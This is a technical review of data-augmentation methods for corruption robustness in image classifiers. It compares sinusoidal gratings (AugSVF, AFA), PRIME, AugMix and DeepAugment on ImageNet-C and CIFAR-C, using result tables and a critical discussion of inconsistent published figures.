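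Most of the improvement from gratings was on noise and digital corruptions, and it grew with severity. At the harshest level, performance on several of these corruptions was more than ten points better than with ordinary AugMix. Performance on contrast and impulse noise got worse. Except on contrast, Soklaski and colleagues did not see the losses on low-frequency corruptions that Gaussian noise training had caused, perhaps because the gratings covered all frequencies and were combined with many other operations.

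The effect on the gratings themselves was much larger. Soklaski and colleagues tested every grating on CIFAR-10, with a phase they had not used in training. At a norm of 2, the worst grating produced an error rate of 83% with AugMix and 15% with AugSVF. At a norm of 4, twice the maximum in training, the worst error rates were 90% and 44%.

The network trained on much weaker gratings than these norms imply. After AugMix's blending, each chain makes up about a sixth of the final picture on average, so a grating of norm 2 at the end of a chain typically has a norm of about 0.33 in the training image. The network's robustness extended to gratings with norms well above 0.33. A later method, AFA, avoids this dilution by training on gratings in a separate branch.

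The improvement on gratings is a poor guide to the improvement on common corruptions. The worst-case error at a norm of 2 fell by 68 points, while the average error on CIFAR-10-C fell by one point. Soklaski and colleagues ask whether robustness to gratings in some range of frequencies reliably implies robustness to corruptions made up of those frequencies. The fog-noise experiment had already shown one case in which it does not.

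Heat maps also depend on whether the grating has the same sign in red, green and blue. Yin and colleagues chose the sign separately for each color, which usually gives colored stripes. Using the same sign for all three gives gray stripes. Soklaski and colleagues found that gray stripes do more harm at high frequencies and colored ones at middle and low frequencies. AugMix looks fairly robust on a map made with random signs, but some fine gray stripes with a norm of only 2 raise its error rate on CIFAR-10 to about 80%.

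### What recent work confirms and revises

Researchers still use heat maps to compare networks. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) reports that its method loses less accuracy than others on CIFAR-10 images with gratings and also does better on corrupted ImageNet-100 images. The paper includes no heat maps for ImageNet-100, so it leaves open whether the first result explains the second.

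The trade-off that Yin and colleagues found between noise and fog now looks avoidable. *FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision transformer without labels on ImageNet-100, adding Gaussian noise to only one random square of each image. The model's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 21.7% to 48.7%. Accuracy on fog and contrast also rose, by about two points each, and clean accuracy rose slightly. The losses were small and mostly on middle-frequency corruptions, such as 1.8 points on Gaussian blur. Leaving most of the image clean probably lets the network keep using fine detail where it is available.

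Training can also alternate between clean and noisy images. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) repeated a cycle of five passes through the data with clean images and one with noisy images. With Gaussian noise, a Wide ResNet's clean error on CIFAR-100 fell from 25.7% to 24.9%, and its average error on corruptions other than noise fell from 47.1% to 43.2%. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet improved by less than one point on both measures. These results show that noise training need not reduce clean accuracy or overall robustness to other corruptions, though the averages could still hide a loss on fog. The amount of noise in training and the way noisy images are interleaved with clean ones evidently matter as much as the noise's spectrum.

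Ordinary networks tolerate low-frequency changes in pictures of everyday objects, but not in all images. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, trained networks to classify tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground, where the useful information is in fine, repetitive patterns. The networks still relied mainly on a few of the lowest frequencies, which mostly carry shading and camera effects. Even the mildest fog reduced their accuracy by up to 70%, while mild Gaussian blur did little harm. Removing the lowest frequencies from the training and test images improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. CIFAR-10 networks used a more balanced range of frequencies and coped better with fog. An augmentation method tuned on CIFAR or ImageNet may therefore protect against changes at the wrong frequencies in medical or industrial images.

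It is also unclear how much of a network's robustness is caused by its preferred frequencies. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex, since this training makes networks more robust to adversarial changes. Across these networks and several controls, robustness had a 0.98 correlation with reliance on a band of middle frequencies. But when they trained new networks to rely on that band, by scrambling the other frequencies in some of the training images, robustness fell. Training networks to rely on the lowest frequencies improved robustness only modestly. They conclude that the frequency preference is probably a by-product of whatever makes the networks robust.

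That experiment concerns adversarial changes, and the answer may differ for common corruptions. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025), a stronger preference for low frequencies was associated with better results on unfamiliar kinds of images but worse results under direct adversarial attack. For noise and blur, the low-pass experiment by Yin and colleagues is still good evidence that frequency plays a causal role, because they changed the available frequencies directly and accuracy changed as predicted. For fog, the corresponding intervention, training on fog noise, had the opposite of the intended effect.

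## Training on sinusoidal noise in a separate branch (AFA)

In AugSVF, AugMix's blending cuts each grating to about a sixth of its strength. Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA) keeps the gratings at full strength. In *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024) train the network on two versions of each picture, one with ordinary augmentation and one with gratings, and normalize them separately.

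### The algorithm

For each batch of training pictures, the program takes these steps:

1. Make a main version of every picture, using only the standard cropping and mirroring or adding a method such as AugMix or PRIME.
2. Make a second version with gratings. For each color channel *c*, draw a frequency *f* uniformly between 1 and the picture's width in pixels, a direction ω uniformly between 0 and 180 degrees, and a strength σ from an exponential distribution. Add the grating and clip the result:

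$$x^a_c = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x_c + \sigma_c\, A_{f_c,\omega_c}\big),$$

where the squared values of the grating *A* add up to one.

3. Run both versions through the same network, with one set of batch-normalization statistics for the main versions and another for the versions with gratings.
4. Average the two classification losses and update the network:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{CE}(\hat y, y) + \text{CE}(y^a, y)\big].$$

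The cross-entropy (CE) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class *y*. If that probability is 80% for the main version and 30% for the version with gratings, the losses are 0.22 and 1.20, and their average is 0.71. Both terms depend on the label, unlike the JSD loss.

The official code, nis-research's *Auxiliary Fourier Augmentation*, uses a mean strength of 10 in its example settings for ImageNet. On a 224×224 picture, a grating of strength 10 changes pixel values by up to 16 gray levels out of 255. If the program draws strengths of 10, 2 and 25 for red, green and blue, the changes reach 16, 3 and 40 levels, and the picture shows strong blue stripes crossed by weaker red ones. About a fifth of the gratings are stronger than 15.7, the norm that Yin and colleagues used for their ImageNet heat maps.

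Vaish and colleagues chose the exponential distribution because it makes large strengths progressively rarer but never impossible. It is also the maximum-entropy distribution for a positive number with a known mean, though they do not give this as a reason. They found that the results depended little on the mean strength and were best at around 10 to 15.

Taken literally, the frequency range exceeds what an image can represent. A row of 224 pixels can represent at most 112 cycles, and 200 cycles produce the same stripes as 24, apart from a shift. The upper half of the range therefore adds no finer horizontal or vertical patterns.

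### Why the gratings get their own statistics

Batch normalization keeps the signals inside a network in a stable range. For each channel of a layer, it subtracts the batch's mean, divides by the batch's standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. It also stores running averages of the means and standard deviations for use at test time.

Suppose a channel that responds to fine stripes has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary pictures, but a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on pictures with gratings. In an evenly mixed batch, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2.5. An ordinary picture with a response of 2, which is above average for ordinary pictures, then gets a normalized value of −0.4, whereas with separate statistics it gets +1. Both branches share the rest of the network, including all its filters, so what it learns from gratings can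 carry over to ordinary pictures. At test time the network uses only the main statistics.

Vaish and colleagues tested this arrangement with ResNet-18. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then corruption accuracy, in percent. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller dataset of 64×64-pixel images in 200 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.2 / 73.7 | 78.3 / 48.3 | 61.6 / 23.9 | 68.9 / 32.9 |
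| Gratings in the main branch | 92.4 / 83.3 | 72.3 / 58.7 | 59.0 / 28.9 | 66.7 / 33.3 |
| Gratings in a separate branch | 94.7 / 88.2 | 77.9 / 62.5 | 62.5 / 33.4 | 68.2 / 35.9 |

On CIFAR-100, gratings in the main branch raise corruption accuracy by 10 points but lower clean accuracy by 6. Putting them in a separate branch raises corruption accuracy by 14 points and lowers clean accuracy by less than half a point. On ImageNet, gratings in the main branch hardly help.

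But the comparison changes more than the statistics. Without the second branch, the network trains almost entirely on pictures with gratings, since fewer than one picture in a thousand has gratings below a tenth of the mean strength in all three channels. Adding the branch means the network also trains on an ordinary version of every picture, which doubles the computation per step. The two-branch ResNets also use a layer called DuBIN, which adds instance normalization, where each picture is rescaled on its own. Running both versions through a single set of statistics would separate these effects, but Vaish and colleagues do not report that experiment.

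The compact convolutional transformer (CCT) uses layer normalization, which works within each picture, so it needs no second set of statistics. AFA still raises the CCT's ImageNet-C accuracy by 8 points, slightly more than for ResNet-50. The robustness therefore seems to come from training on gratings alongside ordinary pictures, while the separate statistics remove an obstacle specific to batch normalization.

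Small differences in these results are weak evidence. The supplement by Vaish and colleagues lists a second standard ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet, with a clean accuracy of 63.6% instead of 61.6%. AFA's clean accuracy of 62.5% falls between the two baselines. Its gain in corruption accuracy, 7 to 9 points, is much larger than the 2-point difference between them.

### What AFA adds to other methods

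The table shows ImageNet-C accuracy in percent without and with AFA. TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen standard operation to each image, and some of its operations overlap with the benchmark's corruptions. In this table, AugMix uses the JSD loss for the two ResNets but not for CCT.

| Main-branch training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | CCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9 → 35.9 | 39.2 → 46.2 | 43.9 → 51.9 |
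| AugMix | 31.5 → 36.8 | 43.4 → 50.6 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| TrivialAugment | 36.9 → 41.4 | 43.4 → 50.3 | 50.2 → 56.0 |
| PRIME | 43.6 → 47.2 | 49.2 → 53.9 | 54.1 → 58.7 |

AFA improves every combination, but it does not replace PRIME. For ResNet-50, PRIME alone gains 10.0 points over standard training and AFA alone gains 7.0. Together they gain 14.7, so AFA adds 4.7 points to PRIME, about two thirds of what it gains alone.

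This fits how the two methods differ, since PRIME's filters rescale gratings already present in a picture and AFA adds new ones. In heat maps by Vaish and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained with PRIME was still sensitive to low and fairly high frequencies. Adding AFA reduced the errors, especially at the fairly high frequencies.

The improvement grows with corruption severity and is largest for noise. It is usually even larger on ImageNet-C-bar, which also includes sinusoidal patterns.

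On the CIFAR sets, AFA helps most when the main branch has only standard augmentation. In that setup, a ResNet-18 reaches 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, close to the 89.8% it reaches with PRIME, and combining AFA with PRIME gives 90.6%. On CIFAR-100-C, adding AFA to PRIME raises ResNet-18's accuracy from 66.2% to 68.5% but makes no difference with CCT.

According to the supplement, ResNet-50 with AugMix did better on most individual corruptions without AFA, perhaps because the network without AFA had trained for 180 passes through the data instead of 90. This is hard to reconcile with the main results, where AFA is ahead on average by about 6 or 7 points, depending on the loss. The AugMix row is therefore less certain than the others.

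### The comparison with AugMax

AFA takes its two-branch design from *AugMax* (2021). AugMax draws random operations as AugMix does, but then adjusts the mixing weights in several gradient steps that increase the network's error. The network normalizes the resulting pictures with a separate set of statistics. AugMax's training objective has two classification losses and a JSD term, and without the JSD term it has the same form as AFA's.

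Vaish and colleagues compared the two methods on ResNet-18, with AugMix in the main branch. The table gives corruption accuracy in percent.

| Second branch and loss | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, JSD loss | 86.5 | 61.6 | 36.3 | 31.5 |
| AugMax, JSD loss | 90.4 | 65.8 | 38.7 | 36.5 |
| AFA, JSD loss | 90.0 | 66.0 | 38.5 | 36.8 |
| AFA, own loss | 89.8 | 66.7 | 38.7 | 41.1 |

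With the same loss, AugMax and AFA score within half a point of each other on all four benchmarks, and each is slightly ahead on two. The AugMax figures for the three smaller datasets come from the original AugMax experiments, so differences this small could easily reflect the training setup. AFA's random gratings do about as well as the mixtures AugMax chooses by a search, which suggests that the search adds little beyond what a second branch of unusual images already provides.

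AFA leads by 4.6 points on ImageNet-C only when it drops the JSD loss, so most of that lead comes from the loss rather than the gratings. The JSD loss seems to have worked badly for this small network. AugMix with the JSD loss reached only 31.5%, below the 32.9% of standard training, and its clean accuracy was also lower, at 65.2% against 68.9%. This is possibly because Vaish and colleagues gave the JSD term a weight of 12, and a small network may lose accuracy when trained so heavily for consistent predictions.

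On ResNet-50, the JSD loss does better instead. AFA with AugMix reaches 50.6% with the JSD loss and 49.1% with AFA's own loss. The simpler loss takes less compute but is not generally better. Training AugMax without the JSD term would show whether it benefits as much on ResNet-18, but Vaish and colleagues do not include that test.

### Twice the computation per step

AFA runs two images through the network for each original, which doubles the computation per training step. The table gives Vaish and colleagues' figures for computation and memory relative to standard training.

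| Method | Computation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| AFA | 2 | 1.62 |
| PRIME | 1 | 2.50 |
| PRIME and AFA | 2 | 3.06 |
| AugMix with the JSD loss | 3 | 2.66 |
| AugMax with the JSD loss | 8 | 2.35 |

AugMax needs four times as much arithmetic as AFA when it takes five gradient steps per picture. This comparison does not measure actual training time.

AFA takes more computation than standard training or PRIME. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, PRIME alone reaches 49.2%, while AFA alone reaches 46.2% with twice the computation. The earlier table compares networks trained for the same number of passes, so the AFA networks used twice the computation, and some of their gains might come from that alone. A fair control would put a second PRIME-augmented image in the extra branch.

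The nearest available comparison is on Tiny ImageNet-C, where PRIME alone reaches 39.7% with ResNet-18. Adding the JSD loss, which requires three pictures per original, raises this to 41.2%. Adding AFA instead, which requires only two, gives 41.1%, and using both gives 43.0%. Here, AFA gives about the same improvement as the JSD loss with less computation, and their gains add up.

### Is the noise adversarial?

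Vaish and colleagues call the images with gratings adversarial. AFA chooses the gratings without using any information from the network, so they aren't adversarial in the usual sense of being calculated to make the network fail.

As part of their case for the word "adversarial", Vaish and colleagues repeated the three-photograph feature plot that Modas and colleagues had used to compare diversity, adding AFA and a standard gradient-based attack. AFA's pattern looked more like the attack's than like PRIME's or TrivialAugment's. Vaish and colleagues also found that the two sets of normalization parameters differed most in the early layers. These observations indicate that the gratings are unusual and difficult for the network, but not that they come close to the worst possible change.

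Tests with optimized attacks support the distinction. In a 2024 bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Auxiliary Frequency-basis Augmentation under adversarial attacks*, Kuiper attacked the CIFAR-10 networks by changing each pixel by up to 8 gray levels. Under AutoAttack, a standard series of four attacks, a ResNet-18's accuracy was 0.00% without AFA and 0.27% with it. With PRIME, it rose from 0.27% to 0.46%.

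AFA did help against the Square attack, the only one of the four that doesn't use the network's gradients. Accuracy rose from 59.2% to 76.9%, or from 70.4% to 72.2% with PRIME. But Kuiper allowed the attack relatively few attempts, so a longer search might succeed more often. Kuiper also found higher accuracy with AFA under smaller changes and concludes that AFA consistently improves adversarial robustness. At the strength of 8 gray levels, however, attacks that use gradients still defeat the network almost every time. AFA's gratings would be more accurately described as random noise outside the usual range of pictures.

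### A later use in medical imaging

Vaish, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations*, later tried AFA on a different task, outlining parts of the heart and prostate in MRI scans. They added it to nnU-Net, a widely used program for such tasks that already includes eight kinds of augmentation, and compared it with MixUp, which blends two training images and their labels. The scores are Dice coefficients, which measure overlap with an expert's outline and equal 1 for a perfect match.

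| Added augmentation | Heart, original scans | Heart, distorted scans | Heart, other hospitals | Prostate, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 0.801 | 0.870 | 0.705 |
| AFA | 0.920 | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.718 |
| MixUp | 0.924 | 0.842 | 0.880 | 0.737 |
| Both | 0.921 | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.732 |

AFA helped considerably on artificially distorted scans, where it slightly outperformed MixUp. It improved results on all 14 distortions, not only on spike noise, which closely resembles AFA's own noise. Spike noise consists of stray values in the scanner's frequency data and appears as stripes across the image.

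On real scans from other sources, AFA's gains were much smaller, and MixUp gained more without any extra computation. AFA alone also placed some outlines less precisely. The researchers suggest that it makes the network less sensitive to high frequencies, which mark the boundaries between tissues. They did not test PRIME, because its color maps assume red, green and blue channels and no version exists for three-dimensional scans. AFA is easier to adapt to images other than photographs because a grating can be added to any grid of numbers.

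## How PRIME compares with more complex methods on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-C

Modas and colleagues claim that PRIME alone is more accurate on corrupted images than either AugMix or DeepAugment alone. They also claim that PRIME combined with DeepAugment beats AugMix combined with DeepAugment, which had the best published result on ImageNet-C at the time. PRIME alone doesn't beat AugMix combined with DeepAugment, and they don't claim that it does.

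### ImageNet-C

The table gives their results for ResNet-50. Every column except the last shows accuracy in percent, and each of the four group columns averages the accuracies for the individual corruptions in that group.

| Training | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2 | 26.7 | 35.1 | 46.0 | 45.6 | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 39.8 | 46.3 | 50.1 | 55.1 | 65.3 |
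| DeepAugment | 52.6 | 55.9 | 45.0 | 54.4 | 56.0 | 60.4 |
| PRIME | 55.0 | 61.1 | 45.3 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 57.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.1 | 59.4 | 54.6 | 57.4 | 61.3 | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment and PRIME | 59.9 | 67.1 | 51.3 | 59.3 | 63.8 | 51.3 |

On these networks, PRIME alone is 6.7 points ahead of AugMix and 2.4 points ahead of DeepAugment, but 3.1 points behind the two combined. Combining DeepAugment with PRIME instead of AugMix gains 1.8 points.

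Much of PRIME's advantage comes from the three noise corruptions, which account for 64% of its lead over AugMix and 44% of its lead over DeepAugment. On the other 12 corruptions, average accuracy is 50.5% with AugMix, 51.8% with DeepAugment and 53.4% with PRIME. DeepAugment with PRIME leads DeepAugment with AugMix mostly because of noise, which accounts for 84% of the difference. On the other 12 corruptions, the two combinations reach 58.1% and 57.7%, respectively.

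PRIME beats DeepAugment on 11 of the 15 corruptions. Apart from noise, its largest leads are on contrast (9.9 points) and zoom blur (6.5 points). It loses by 6.0 points on pixelation and 4.1 on defocus blur, and by about a point or less on glass and motion blur. DeepAugment's lead on pixelation may come from its image networks, which could produce similar artifacts.

### ImageNet-100 and CIFAR

On the smaller datasets, Modas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each method for 100 epochs, using the JSD loss for AugMix and PRIME. The table gives corruption accuracy in percent.

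| Training | ImageNet-100-C | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.7 | 74.0 | 51.9 |
| AugMix | 60.7 | 88.6 | 64.9 |
| DeepAugment | 67.7 | – | – |
| PRIME | 71.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 73.1 | – | – |
| DeepAugment and PRIME | 74.9 | – | – |

The ranking on ImageNet-100-C is the same as on ImageNet-C, but PRIME's lead over AugMix is larger, at 10.9 points. The noise corruptions again account for about two thirds of that lead. PRIME averages 80% on them and AugMix 45%.

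On CIFAR-10-C, PRIME leads AugMix by only 1.2 points. It is better on eight corruptions and worse on seven. Its lead comes from noise, where it averages 4.6 points more, and glass blur, where it scores 6.4 points more. On the remaining 11 corruptions, AugMix is ahead by 0.2 points on average. On CIFAR-100-C, PRIME is better on 11 of the 15 corruptions.

The CIFAR columns have no DeepAugment results. Modas and colleagues write that DeepAugment can't be applied to CIFAR-100 because the pretrained image networks it needs aren't available there. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) got around this by enlarging the images first. With a Wide ResNet, adding DeepAugment to AugMix raised accuracy from 86.6% to 88.7% on CIFAR-10-C, but only from 63.0% to 63.4% on CIFAR-100-C. DeepAugment therefore seems a much weaker competitor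 to PRIME on small images than on ImageNet.

### Blur, fog and contrast

The differences between PRIME and AugMix on blur follow the same pattern in all four datasets. The table shows PRIME's accuracy minus AugMix's, in percentage points.

| Corruption | ImageNet | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | −0.1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| Motion blur | −5.1 | −3.3 | −1.6 | −2.1 |
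| Zoom blur | −3.0 | −2.8 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Glass blur | +4.1 | +13.0 | +6.4 | +11.0 |
| Fog | +7.0 | −3.0 | −2.1 | −0.1 |
| Contrast | +7.1 | +8.7 | +1.9 | +7.0 |

The losses on defocus and motion blur are expected, since AugMix's shifts and shears imitate these blurs better than PRIME's warps do. The large gains on glass blur are some evidence that the program uses the very high published cutoffs, which make the warps resemble frosted glass. Training on speckled pictures could also contribute to these gains.

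PRIME's results on fog vary by dataset. Its blends of clipped filters often look foggy, and it beats AugMix on fog by 7 points on ImageNet. But it loses by 3 points on ImageNet-100, although Modas and colleagues report improvements there on everything except certain blurs. When each method is combined with DeepAugment, AugMix's lead on ImageNet-100 fog grows to 4.8 points. PRIME's gains on contrast are more consistent, so the blends seem to prepare a network for lower contrast more reliably than for fog.

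### Mild and severe corruptions

PRIME's lead grows with the severity of the corruption. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C in percent.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.6 | 49.8 | 39.8 | 27.7 | 18.0 |
| AugMix | 66.7 | 58.3 | 51.1 | 39.1 | 26.5 |
| DeepAugment | 69.0 | 61.7 | 55.4 | 44.9 | 32.1 |
| PRIME | 68.9 | 63.1 | 56.9 | 48.3 | 37.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 70.3 | 64.5 | 60.5 | 53.0 | 42.2 |
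| DeepAugment and PRIME | 70.8 | 66.3 | 61.6 | 55.1 | 45.9 |

PRIME and DeepAugment are practically tied at the mildest corruption level, but PRIME is 5.5 points ahead at the harshest. The gap between the two combinations also grows, from 0.5 to 3.7 points.

The other datasets show the same trend. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix is slightly better than PRIME at the two mildest levels and 3.9 points worse at the harshest. On ImageNet-100-C, PRIME's lead over AugMix grows from 1.3 to 21.2 points.

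The benchmark weights all five severities equally, but few real photo collections contain as many badly damaged pictures as slightly damaged ones. On a collection with mostly mild damage, PRIME and DeepAugment would reach similar accuracy, still well above that of standard training.

### Adapting to the corruption at test time

The comparisons so far assume that the network stays fixed after training. If a few corrupted pictures are available, even without labels, one can adjust the network's batch-normalization statistics to them. Modas and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-100-C by replacing each stored mean or variance $z_s$ with

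$$\hat z = \frac{N}{N+n}\,z_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the same statistic computed from *n* corrupted pictures and *N* sets the weight of the old value. With *n* = 8 and *N* = 16, the new statistics consist of two thirds old and one third new. This small change raises PRIME from 71.6% to 75.3% and DeepAugment from 67.7% to 72.7%, which narrows PRIME's lead from 3.9 to 2.6 points.

AugMix rises from 60.7% to 73.0% when adapted with 400 corrupted pictures and no weight on the old statistics, which is higher than PRIME without adaptation. Unlike PRIME, however, adaptation requires pictures with the same corruption.

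### Differences in training

The ImageNet-C comparison is less controlled than the one on the smaller datasets. Modas and colleagues took the standard, AugMix and DeepAugment networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, instead of training them. For PRIME, they fine-tuned PyTorch's pretrained ResNet-50 on PRIME-augmented images with a low learning rate. This procedure comes from Hendrycks and colleagues' work on DeepAugment, so it is more likely to distort the comparison with AugMix than the one with DeepAugment.

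Another difference puts PRIME at a disadvantage. Modas and colleagues left out the JSD loss on ImageNet to save computation, while the AugMix network used it. Their code repository lists a later PRIME network that was trained with the loss and reaches 56.4%, still below the 58.1% of DeepAugment and AugMix combined.

In the AFA experiments, Vaish and colleagues trained PRIME and the competing methods from scratch. With a ResNet-50, PRIME scored 49.2% on ImageNet-C and AugMix scored 43.4%, both lower than in the original comparison. PRIME's lead of 5.8 points was close to the original 6.7, even though AugMix again used the JSD loss and PRIME did not. With CCT, the lead was 6.8 points.

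PRIME also clearly outperformed two methods that Modas and colleagues had not tested. TrivialAugment only matched AugMix. APR-SP, a frequency-based method, reached 42.9%. It mixes the strengths of the striped patterns that make up images so that networks rely more on where the stripes fall.

The training setup affects a method's score about as much as the choice of method does. For a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, the mCE is 65.3 for the public network, 72.0 in the experiments by Vaish and colleagues, and 72.8 after 90 epochs in *Suppress and Diversify* by Yang and colleagues. These scores span 7.5 points, nearly as much as the 7.8-point gap between PRIME's original 57.5 and the public AugMix network's 65.3. PRIME's mCE rises to 64.9 in the setup of Vaish and colleagues, so comparing that score with the public AugMix network's would make PRIME look hardly better than AugMix.

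Small differences between methods may also be due to chance. Modas and colleagues report one figure per method, with no measure of variation between training runs. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with their own method eight times, changing only the random seed, and its ImageNet-C accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, with a standard deviation of about one point. PRIME may vary less, but its 2.4-point lead over DeepAugment, based on one network per method, is only moderately strong evidence that it performs better.

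Vaish and colleagues did not retrain DeepAugment, so their results don't help settle whether PRIME outperforms it. The main further support for PRIME's lead over DeepAugment comes from ImageNet-100, where PRIME is 3.9 points ahead with the JSD loss but only 1.1 ahead without it. PRIME's lead over AugMix is much better established.

### Inconsistent figures

Modas and colleagues published several inconsistent figures. The inconsistencies do not reverse the ranking, but they affect the size of the gains and the comparison with other studies.

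- **Standard ResNet-50:** Their main table gives a corruption accuracy of 38.1%, and their detailed tables give 39.2%. The individual corruptions average about 39.1%, and Vaish and colleagues also report 39.2%, so the lower figure is probably a mistake. It would inflate PRIME's gain over standard training from 15.8 to 16.9 points.
- **mCE on ImageNet:** The caption of the main table says that the mCE is relative to the standard network. That network would then score 100, but the table lists 76.7, its AlexNet-based score. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) also lists AugMix's 65.3 as an mCE relative to AlexNet. Under the caption's definition, PRIME would score about 75 instead of 57.5. The caption is correct for ImageNet-100.
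- **CIFAR results:** The code repository of Modas and colleagues gives PRIME 89.0% on CIFAR-10-C and 68.3% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 89.8% and 68.2% in the paper. With the lower figure, the lead over AugMix on CIFAR-10-C shrinks from 1.2 to 0.4 points.
- **Impulse noise:** The paper's text describes AugMix as slightly better than PRIME on impulse noise in the CIFAR sets. The paper's own table shows the opposite, with PRIME ahead by 2.8 points on CIFAR-10-C and 7.5 on CIFAR-100-C.

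The uncertainty about CIFAR-10-C matters most because PRIME's lead there is so small. Vaish and colleagues found a larger lead on a ResNet-18, with 89.8% for PRIME and 86.5% for AugMix. PRIME is probably somewhat better on CIFAR-10-C, but the margin depends on how well AugMix is trained.

### PushPull-Net: changing the network as well

PRIME changes only the training pictures, so one can combine it with a more robust network design. Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues (2024), in *PushPull-Net*, replaced the first layer of a ResNet with one modeled on cells in the visual cortex. Each ordinary filter *w* in this layer, the "push" filter, gets a "pull" filter that responds to the opposite pattern of light and dark:

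$$w_{\text{pull}} = w_{\max} + w_{\min} - w,$$

where $w_{\max}$ and $w_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest weights in *w*. If the push filter has the weights −1, 0 and 1, the pull filter has 1, 0 and −1. The first responds to edges that get brighter from left to right, and the second to edges that get darker.

The layer's output is

$$r(x * w) - \alpha\, r(x * w_{\text{pull}} * \mathbf 1) + b ,$$

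where *r* sets negative values to zero, $\mathbf 1$ averages over a small block of pixels, *b* is a constant and α controls how much of the pull response the layer subtracts. At a clear edge of the right kind, the push response is strong and the pull response weak, so the edge remains visible to the rest of the network. In areas without such an edge, the two responses are of similar size and largely cancel, which suppresses some of the noise. The network learns α during training.

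Bennabhaktula and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 20 passes with and without the new layer. The table shows their ImageNet-C error rates converted to percent accuracy.

| Augmentation | Ordinary first layer | PushPull layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 35.5 |
| AutoAugment | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| AugMix | 38.8 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 47.8 | 50.1 |

The new layer adds 2 to 3 points in every row. PRIME adds 14.5 points with the ordinary layer and beats AugMix by 9.0 points. PRIME has now beaten AugMix in three different training setups, although the PushPull and AFA studies share an author and so aren't fully independent.

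Bennabhaktula and colleagues describe their best network's mCE of 49.95% as the best ever reported for a ResNet-50, but the original PRIME network has a lower error, 45.0, on the same scale, and PRIME combined with DeepAugment scores 40.1. Their mCE is the plain average error, without division by AlexNet's errors, so it isn't comparable with the AlexNet-based 51.3 of DeepAugment and PRIME together. In the AFA study, networks with accuracy similar to that of Bennabhaktula and colleagues' best network have an AlexNet-based mCE of about 63 to 65. The PushPull layer improves PRIME under the same short training.

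### Newer methods

On CIFAR, several newer methods have higher published scores than PRIME. Siedel and colleagues, for example, train on a mixture of original pictures and synthetic ones from a diffusion model, redraw some of both in the style of paintings, and apply TrivialAugment. To redraw a picture, a network converts it into internal features, replaces their means and standard deviations with those of a painting's features, and converts the result back into a picture, which keeps the shapes but changes the textures.

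They compared this pipeline with other methods on a Wide ResNet. One of these methods, NoisyMix, combines AugMix and the JSD loss with blending of different images and noise in the network's internal features. The table gives corruption accuracy in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.6 | 48.1 |
| AugMix | 86.6 | 63.0 |
| TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise | 91.7 | 71.2 |
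| NoisyMix | 92.4 | 72.4 |
| Stylized synthetic pipeline | 91.4 | 71.1 |
| Stylized synthetic pipeline, random erasing and noise | 92.4 | 72.9 |

Siedel and colleagues' best networks reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C after 600 passes through the data. PRIME's published figures are 89.8% and 68.2%. Siedel and colleagues did not test PRIME, and they used a different network and training recipe, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the difference between the methods. Comparing each method with its own baseline partly corrects for this. PRIME eliminates 61% of the standard network's errors on CIFAR-10-C and 34% on CIFAR-100-C. The stylized pipeline with random erasing and noise eliminates 73% and 48%, without the longer training.

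The third row is at least as relevant to PRIME, because it shows that another set of simple operations can do very well. TrivialAugment, random erasing (which blanks out part of a picture) and noise eliminate 71% of the errors on CIFAR-10-C and 44% on CIFAR-100-C. But some of TrivialAugment's operations overlap with the test corruptions. Siedel and colleagues left out the kinds of noise in the test sets but still trained on added noise, which PRIME avoids. The result therefore supports simple augmentation in general, but not PRIME's particular ingredients.

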